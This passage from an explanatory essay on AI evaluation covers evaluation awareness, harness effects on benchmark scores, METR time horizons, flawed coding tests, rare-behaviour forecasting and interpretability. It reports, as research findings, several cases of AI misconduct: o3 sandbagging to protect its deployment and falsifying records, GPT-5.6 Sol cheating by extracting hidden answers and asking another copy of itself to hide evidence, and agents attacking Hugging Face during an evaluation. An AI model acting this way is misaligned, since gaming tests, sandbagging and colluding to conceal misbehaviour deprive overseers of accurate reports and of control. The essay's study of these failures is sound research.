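
Suppressing a pattern may also make a model less capable in general. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* discusses controlling for this by comparing the result with random changes that reduce performance equally. Anthropic used random changes as controls, but apparently didn't match them this way.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling them that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of attempts in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. It also didn't measure whether the models could recognise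 a test, since they were told they were in one. If the results hold up, they show that a newer model can respond strongly to information that had little effect on an older one.

### Better behaviour outside the test

Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in the comparable real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the opposite of the usual worry, that models will behave well in tests and badly in real use.

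The researchers' explanation is that the models often misjudged what the test was for. Infobae gives these results:

| What the model thought the test measured | Warnings respected |
|---|---|
| Respect for warnings, which was correct | 61.3% |
| Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material | 22.8% |
| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that suspects a trick may mistake a genuine warning for the trick and ignore it. The table doesn't prove that the wrong guess caused the failure, because confusing cases might cause both. The match between test and real cases was also only approximate. Still, OpenAI found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it underestimated all of them.

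An overall rate of awareness can therefore hide effects that work in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) makes the same point about safety tests and recommends reporting which kind of test models think they are in.

### Evidence of intent

The test in which a high score would prevent deployment comes closest to testing for intent, because reversing the rule changes the incentive without changing the questions. On this test, o3 misbehaved, for example by deliberately scoring low, in 1.7% of attempts at the experimental stage and 10.8% at release. Schoen and Nitishinskaya judge that the released model was at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or abilities.

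That is a reason to take deliberate deception seriously, but it isn't conclusive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also say that the reasons for the earlier model's misbehaviour can't be inferred directly from what it wrote. They found no sign of a generally malicious character in it, and metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour.

Later training can make intent harder to judge. In a scenario that tempted it to falsify records, o3 did so in 95.2% of attempts late in the experimental stage and 0.7% after release. Metagaming in its written reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Either the model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons, or it had learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight. The percentages would be the same in both cases, and the researchers were still working on a way to distinguish the two.

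## What a test result does and does not establish

A test score may misrepresent what a model can do even if the model can't recognise the test. If a model repairs a faulty program during a test, then it can repair that program, unless it had seen the answer or tricked the grader. If it fails, the tester knows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts. A capability is something a system can do under some achievable conditions, so one success demonstrates it, but a tester would have to try every achievable condition to demonstrate its absence.

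CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* summarises the International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared. According to the summary, tests before release don't always predict how a system behaves in the real world. The evaluation gap is the difference between what tests show about a system and what it can or will do in use. Evaluation awareness is one cause of this gap, but there are several more ordinary ones. A model may do worse in use because real work is messier than a test, or better because users give it better tools or more attempts.

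### One model, two scores

Testers use "elicitation" to mean whatever brings out a capability, including prompts, tools, sampling and further training. An important part is the harness, the software that passes each observation to the model and carries out the model's actions.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal for themselves. The score compares how efficiently a player gets through the games with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The two runs also used different amounts of reasoning, but this doesn't explain the difference:

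| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differed mainly in how they handled the model's memory. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

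OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see only its past moves and brief notes about them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the same conclusion.

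ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface, which makes it better for comparing models. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The 62.7% score is a serious underestimate of Astra's ability to learn unfamiliar games.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. Astra was still far better than Sol, but the published comparison greatly exaggerated the improvement.

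### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can also be too easy to show how much a model can do. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it would succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, not the time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. People first do most of the tasks to establish how long each takes. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

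METR needs enough tasks on both sides of that point to locate it. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. By May this was no longer enough, and METR could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder later noted that only five of the 228 tasks take a person at least 16 hours.

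Five tasks can't establish much, because a model that could do only 55% of all 16-hour tasks would still pass all five about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Repeating each task six times helps less than one might expect, since attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. On tasks near its horizon, a GPT-5 agent always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

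METR had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

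| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. None of the three ways of scoring cheating is satisfactory. Counting it as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, and nobody knows whether that's true. Counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

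METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still judged that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models, but based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. By extracting an answer from hidden source code, Sol also showed that it is good at finding weaknesses in software, even if the task was meant to measure something else.

In November, METR replaced its collection with one that includes much longer tasks. The full title of its announcement, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that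 rate, models would outgrow a test in about seven months if its longest tasks were four times as long as those they can complete now.

### Correct answers marked wrong

Sometimes a model succeeds and the grader records a failure. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repairs to real open-source software. A model receives the unrepaired code and a description of the problem, and hidden tests check its solution. In 2024, OpenAI tried to make the set reliable by having three experts review each problem.

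In 2026 it went back to 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
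| Tests check for something the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions this name, so a programmer who fixes the fault correctly but gives the function a different name will fail. In another, the original change fixed three faults in a mathematical function. The description covers one of them, but the tests check all three.

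The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI picked because a good model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 of the full set of 500. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, close to that limit, so much of the remaining shortfall may have come from faulty tests rather than the models.

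Leaked answers inflate scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the software's published release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, giving GPT-5 up to 15 turns to try different approaches. All three models could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash supplied the text of a task and the exact fix when given only the problem's ID number. These models had evidently seen at least some of the answers in training, so their successes on those problems are poor evidence that they could repair unfamiliar software.

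OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer leaks and no model that could reproduce a complete solution from memory. But according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of that set's 731 public tasks too.

### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A perfectly fair test can still have too few trials. The pass@k calculation applies to rare behaviour too. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of trials, the chance of never seeing it in 300 trials is

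0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So if a behaviour doesn't occur in 300 trials, a rate of up to about 1% remains possible at 95% confidence. Such a rate would produce 10,000 cases in a million uses. When there are many trials, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by their number:

| Trials without a case | Highest rate still possible | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
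| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The limit also holds only if the trials resemble real use, so it doesn't apply when users ask for things the testers never tried.

Running each prompt once and recording whether the behaviour occurred wastes information. A model that refuses a request may have had a chance of one in ten of complying, or one in a billion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast what will happen with many more prompts than they test. The method has four steps:

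1. For each prompt in the test, measure the chance that the model's response shows the behaviour. For a particular response, this can be calculated from the probabilities the model gives to each token, without waiting for a rare event.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest chances.
3. Convert each chance p to −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. For the most extreme prompts, the points usually lie close to a straight line.
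4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use.

Here is an invented example in which the worst prompt out of 100 has a chance of 1 in 10⁸, and the worst out of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved, and on this scale a straight line means that it halves again with every tenfold increase in prompts:

| Number of prompts | Chance for the worst prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|
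| 100 | 1 in 100,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But among 100,000 prompts, one would probably produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

Even if each prompt has only a small chance of producing a behaviour, the behaviour can appear over many prompts, just as a problem can be solved over many attempts.

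Jones and colleagues tried the method on several Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

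A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true rate behind a forecast of 1 in 100 could be anywhere from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. Some forecasts missed by much more, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. Most of these forecasts also concerned one exact sentence, although a user could get the same information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the team counted any response containing a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

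The larger sets of prompts came from the same source as the smaller ones, and the team never made forecasts for deployments more than about a thousand times the size of the test. Real users change their requests when one fails, and they find uses that nobody tested. Like Howe's forecasts, the method works only for a behaviour somebody has already defined.

### What narrows the gap

Training a model on a task before testing it can reveal what it could do with more preparation, as with the Manufactoria puzzles that Sun and colleagues' model solved only after training. Such a result does not show that the model could already do the task, because the training may have created the ability.

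Developers can hold back some scenarios to guard against leaked answers and against tuning a system to the test. METR chooses its harness and fixes problems on a small development set, then measures the model on a separate, larger one. Results on the available and held-back scenarios can differ substantially. ARC Prize reports that one entrant in its 2026 competition found that results on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores.

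New scenarios from the same designers can repeat the same mistakes. The Tartu team's cars drove around red lights, but the team noticed this only in CARLA, a simulator that other people had written. It could have held back a thousand junctions for testing in its own simulator without discovering the problem.

Open-ended search means examining what a system does without a fixed list of things to find. When ARC Prize's staff read through Astra's games, they saw that it had invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote one program to model moving guards in a maze and another to check its predictions against what it observed. Nobody had asked for the notation or the programs, and the score alone wouldn't have revealed them.

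Reading transcripts is slow, so developers would like models to do the searching. OpenAI's search for leaked answers worked well, but GPT-5 had a precisely defined target. In METR's November tests, models had the harder task of designing new evaluations. METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For now, deciding what is worth testing seems to depend mostly on people.

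Monitoring covers far more scenarios than any test, and the scenarios are real. METR credits OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol with revealing several incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these, but it would be more worried if a later model showed far fewer, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It says an ordinary test before release can't determine whether such a model misbehaves less or hides it better.

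Use can also show that tests overstated what a model can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In a breakdown by type of work, they succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses company data of this kind to argue that METR's time horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks AI can do in real research. METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's, but it is a good reason not to treat a time horizon as a measure of what a model can do in someone's job.

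Even together, these methods can't establish that a system lacks a capability nobody has thought of. The hide-and-seek team couldn't have trained the seekers to surf on boxes, or held back arenas to test for it, without first thinking of it. Watching games could reveal box surfing only once the players were doing it. Even a thorough search at 200 million games would probably have found nothing, and that result would have been correct at the time.

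## The argument that capabilities grow faster than understanding

Tests, probes and forecasts all work best for a capability that somebody has already thought of. If training produces capabilities faster than people discover them, developers will know less and less about the systems they release. The argument that this is happening has four premises:

1. Training selects for outcomes and not for methods that the designers know.
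2. Success across varied scenarios brings capabilities beyond the ones the designers named.
3. Designers know only the capabilities that they named, tested for or read from the system's internals.
4. Testing and interpretability improve more slowly than capabilities do.

The first three premises imply that designers will miss something, but not that they will miss more each year, so the claim about growth depends mainly on the fourth.

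### The first three premises

The first premise is true of most of this training, but designers can choose otherwise. SPACeR keeps simulated drivers close to a model of human driving. Designers usually reward outcomes because they want the system to find better methods than their own, as TD-Gammon did with its opening move.

The second premise holds only in some cases. The world-model theorem gives a reason to expect a sufficiently general agent to have predictive abilities that its designers did not name, and the hide-and-seek players learned to surf on boxes. But the Tartu cars never learned what stop lines are for, because nothing in their reward depended on it. A system is likely to acquire an unnamed capability only if it raises the reward or comes with something that does.

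The third premise is too strong as stated, because designers can also predict capabilities. The Tartu team might have predicted the way around red lights from its own code, and Howe used a structure that forms earlier to forecast when induction would appear. The argument needs only the weaker premise that designers can't count on knowing about a capability they never looked for.

### Comparing the rates

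Researchers can roughly measure the growth of capabilities by the length of the tasks that models can complete, but they have no equivalent measure for understanding, and it isn't obvious what they would count.

Suppose a model has 100 capabilities and its developer knows about 50 of them. The next model has 200, and the developer knows about 120. The number of known capabilities has grown by a factor of 2.4, while the total has only doubled, so the fourth premise is false in this example. The known share has risen from 50% to 60%, but the number of unknown capabilities has also risen, from 50 to 80, so more of them could cause unpleasant surprises.

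The discovery lag is the time between a capability appearing and someone finding it. It is a more practical measure than the number of capabilities, which nobody can count because "arithmetic" could be one capability or a thousand.

### How long people took to find step-by-step reasoning

The best-known example is chain-of-thought prompting. Google's *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought* (2022) reports that the technique let models with around 100 billion parameters solve problems they couldn't solve with standard prompts. In *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, the software researcher Andy Matuschak counts 19 months between the GPT-3 paper and the first chain-of-thought paper. He takes this as a sign that developers may not be able to evaluate a model's capabilities reliably before release.

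But some users had found the technique much earlier. *NN Inner Monologue*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, says that people experimenting with GPT-3 and AI Dungeon discovered it in July 2020, about two months after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 failed most multiplication problems when asked directly, but users got it to solve some by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step. Enthusiasts discussed this widely, and several academic groups later rediscovered it. People who relied on research papers learned of it about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper.

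The hidden ability could be large. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) tested a later relative of GPT-3 on two sets of math word problems. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) then used an automated search to find a better instruction for the same model.

| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 17.7% | 10.4% |
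| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Longer instruction found by automated search | 82.0% | 43.0% |
| Eight solved examples with the steps written out | 93.0% | 48.7% |

The last row uses the method from the original chain-of-thought paper. So the instructions researchers found later made the ability easier to bring out but didn't beat the first method. This is mildly reassuring, because people found most of the improvement at once.

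A lag of the same length leaves people further behind when capabilities grow faster. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 during a two-month lag and about 39 during a 19-month lag.

One example can't show whether lags are getting longer or shorter, and nobody seems to have compiled a larger set. Even a larger set would be hard to interpret, because it could include only capabilities that someone had found. If people discovered three of a model's capabilities 3, 9 and 36 months after its release, a survey after one year would include only the first two and give an average lag of 6 months, although the average for all three is 16. Recent models will always seem to have short lags, because the capabilities that take longer to find haven't been found yet.

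### How fast interpretability is advancing

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that interpretability is in a race with model intelligence and has to catch up. He would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, much as an MRI scan does in a patient. But he thinks systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aims for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

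He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, which would be about 3% of that total at most. The billion figure is a guess, and finding a feature is only the start of understanding what a model does with it.

What researchers could do at each stage is better evidence of how fast understanding has grown. Before 2020, they had identified neurons in image models that respond to things like car wheels. From 2021, they found simple copying mechanisms in language models. By 2025, they could trace the circuits that take a model from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when it is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei says nobody could trace such steps a year earlier. This is rapid progress, but he expects a model to contain millions of these circuits, and people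 had found only a small number by hand.

He also describes an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw and other teams tried to identify it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This resembles the search for an unknown capability more closely than most tests do, because the investigators didn't know which flaw they were looking for. But they knew there was one, whereas a developer examining a new model doesn't know whether there is anything left to find, or when to stop looking.

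Amodei's case for urgency doesn't require knowing exactly how fast capabilities and understanding are growing. If powerful systems might arrive before good tools for examining them, there is reason to speed up work on the tools now. He does have a commercial interest in making these forecasts, since he says Anthropic will try to use interpretability to gain an advantage over its competitors.

### Automated researchers

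Automation could speed up safety research as well as capabilities. The best evidence for this comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and inventing claims. For each one, they set five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on a small open model:

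1. An agent reads earlier research and the other agents' results, then proposes a training method.
2. It applies the method to the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
3. A separate program tests the trained model on three to five benchmarks and returns a score.
4. The agent tries again, for up to 48 hours.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

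(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model behaved well 60% of the time before training and 80% afterwards, it scores 0.5. The overall score is the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that fails to improve even one of them scores zero.

The agents reduced all ten failures. For each failure, their leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each of the agents' winning methods was the best of about 150.

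The models in these experiments had only about 2 to 7 billion parameters. In a separate trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

This is impressive work on repairing known failures, but finding unknown ones is a different problem. The agents began with a definition of the failure and a list of benchmarks, so they could measure whether each attempt brought them closer to fixing it. They couldn't do this with an unknown failure because, as Chen and colleagues write, without benchmarks the agents have "nothing to hill-climb against". Even a known failure needs several good measures, since training against a single benchmark didn't produce improvements that generalised.

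They suggest training a model to predict which new failures the next generation of systems will have, using the surprises from earlier generations as examples. That would address the right problem, but it needs a good record of past surprises. They also propose turning a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. This could shorten the time between discovering a failure and fixing it, but someone would still have to discover it first.

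Chen and colleagues also give a reason the fourth premise might be true. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In 48 hours, an agent could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs but observe only one two-day task. The researchers worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. This is plausible but unmeasured. But developers who train agents for multi-day work also have to wait days to see how a task ends.

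### Why deployment might matter more

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the speed of technical progress matters less than this argument assumes. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argues that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is much slower. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use predictions to make decisions about people, such as judging the risk that someone will commit a crime, most of which use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Organisations also expect a system to prove itself on minor tasks before they trust it with important ones, which gives unexpected behaviour time to show up.

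One answer to the argument is that some forms of control don't depend on knowing everything a model can do. Operators can monitor the model, give it access only to what its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install automatic shut-offs. For example, a working backup restores deleted files regardless of which unforeseen ability led the model to delete them. This is a serious answer because it accepts that designers will remain ignorant of some capabilities and tries to limit the harm.

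It is less convincing about harm during development. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an evaluation, and nobody had deployed them. The attack supports the emphasis on restricting access, but it also shows that slow adoption can't be the only protection.

The journalist Derek Thompson has argued that risks unknown even to developers make AI unlike earlier technologies and justify restricting what companies release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because openly available models soon catch up. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by paying people to report software faults and by screening orders for synthetic biological material.

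They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Slow adoption is therefore better protection against accidents than against misuse. Some kinds of resilience also require foresight. Screening biological orders depends on already knowing that someone might misuse them, whereas backups help against dangers nobody has thought of.

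### Using things before anyone can explain them

Another objection is that people don't need to understand a thing to use it safely. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't explain how it relieves pain until 1971. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot published his theory of their efficiency in 1824. If doctors and engineers could manage without explanations, perhaps AI developers can too.

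Using a technology before understanding it has worked when the technology behaved consistently and trials resembled use. An aspirin tablet today contains the same compound as one from 1950, and it has the same effect whether or not anyone is studying it. Even so, doctors didn't link aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous illness in children, until around 1980, some 80 years after the drug was introduced. Steam power was not especially safe either. Narayanan and Kapoor include nineteenth-century American steamboats among the industries where competition reduced safety, and they credit regulation with ending this kind of competition.

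In *Learning through Simulation*, Sara Aronowitz and Tania Lombrozo explain how people can learn from a process they don't understand. If a wide glass and a narrow one of equal height are filled to the same level and tilted at the same rate, the wide one spills first. People often get this wrong, but many answer correctly after imagining the glasses in their hands and tilting them. They have learned something true without knowing which features of the imagined scene produced the answer, or why they should trust it.

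Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that learning from one such simulation is fragile. Repeating it with variations, such as imagining the glasses nearly full or nearly empty, helps because it reveals what the answer depends on. Comparing the results with the real world also helps. A golfer whose imagined shots always land too far left can discover this only by hitting real balls, and even an expert has to recalibrate when conditions change.

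On this account, backgammon players could reasonably learn from TD-Gammon without knowing how it evaluated positions, because they varied the positions and then tried its moves in tournaments. But Aronowitz and Lombrozo define learning as coming to know the answer to a question someone has posed, so repeated trials can show how far to trust a system's answers but may not reveal an ability nobody has asked about.

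AI models meet the first condition only partly. A released model's parameters can stay fixed, but its behaviour also depends on the software around it, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Unlike a tablet, a model may also recognise that it is in a trial and act differently.

The second condition depends on how developers introduce a system. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because companies let them drive in harder conditions only after they had done well in easier ones, which kept each trial close to the next stage of use. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could rely on a diagnosis a doctor had already made. Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically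 in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it.
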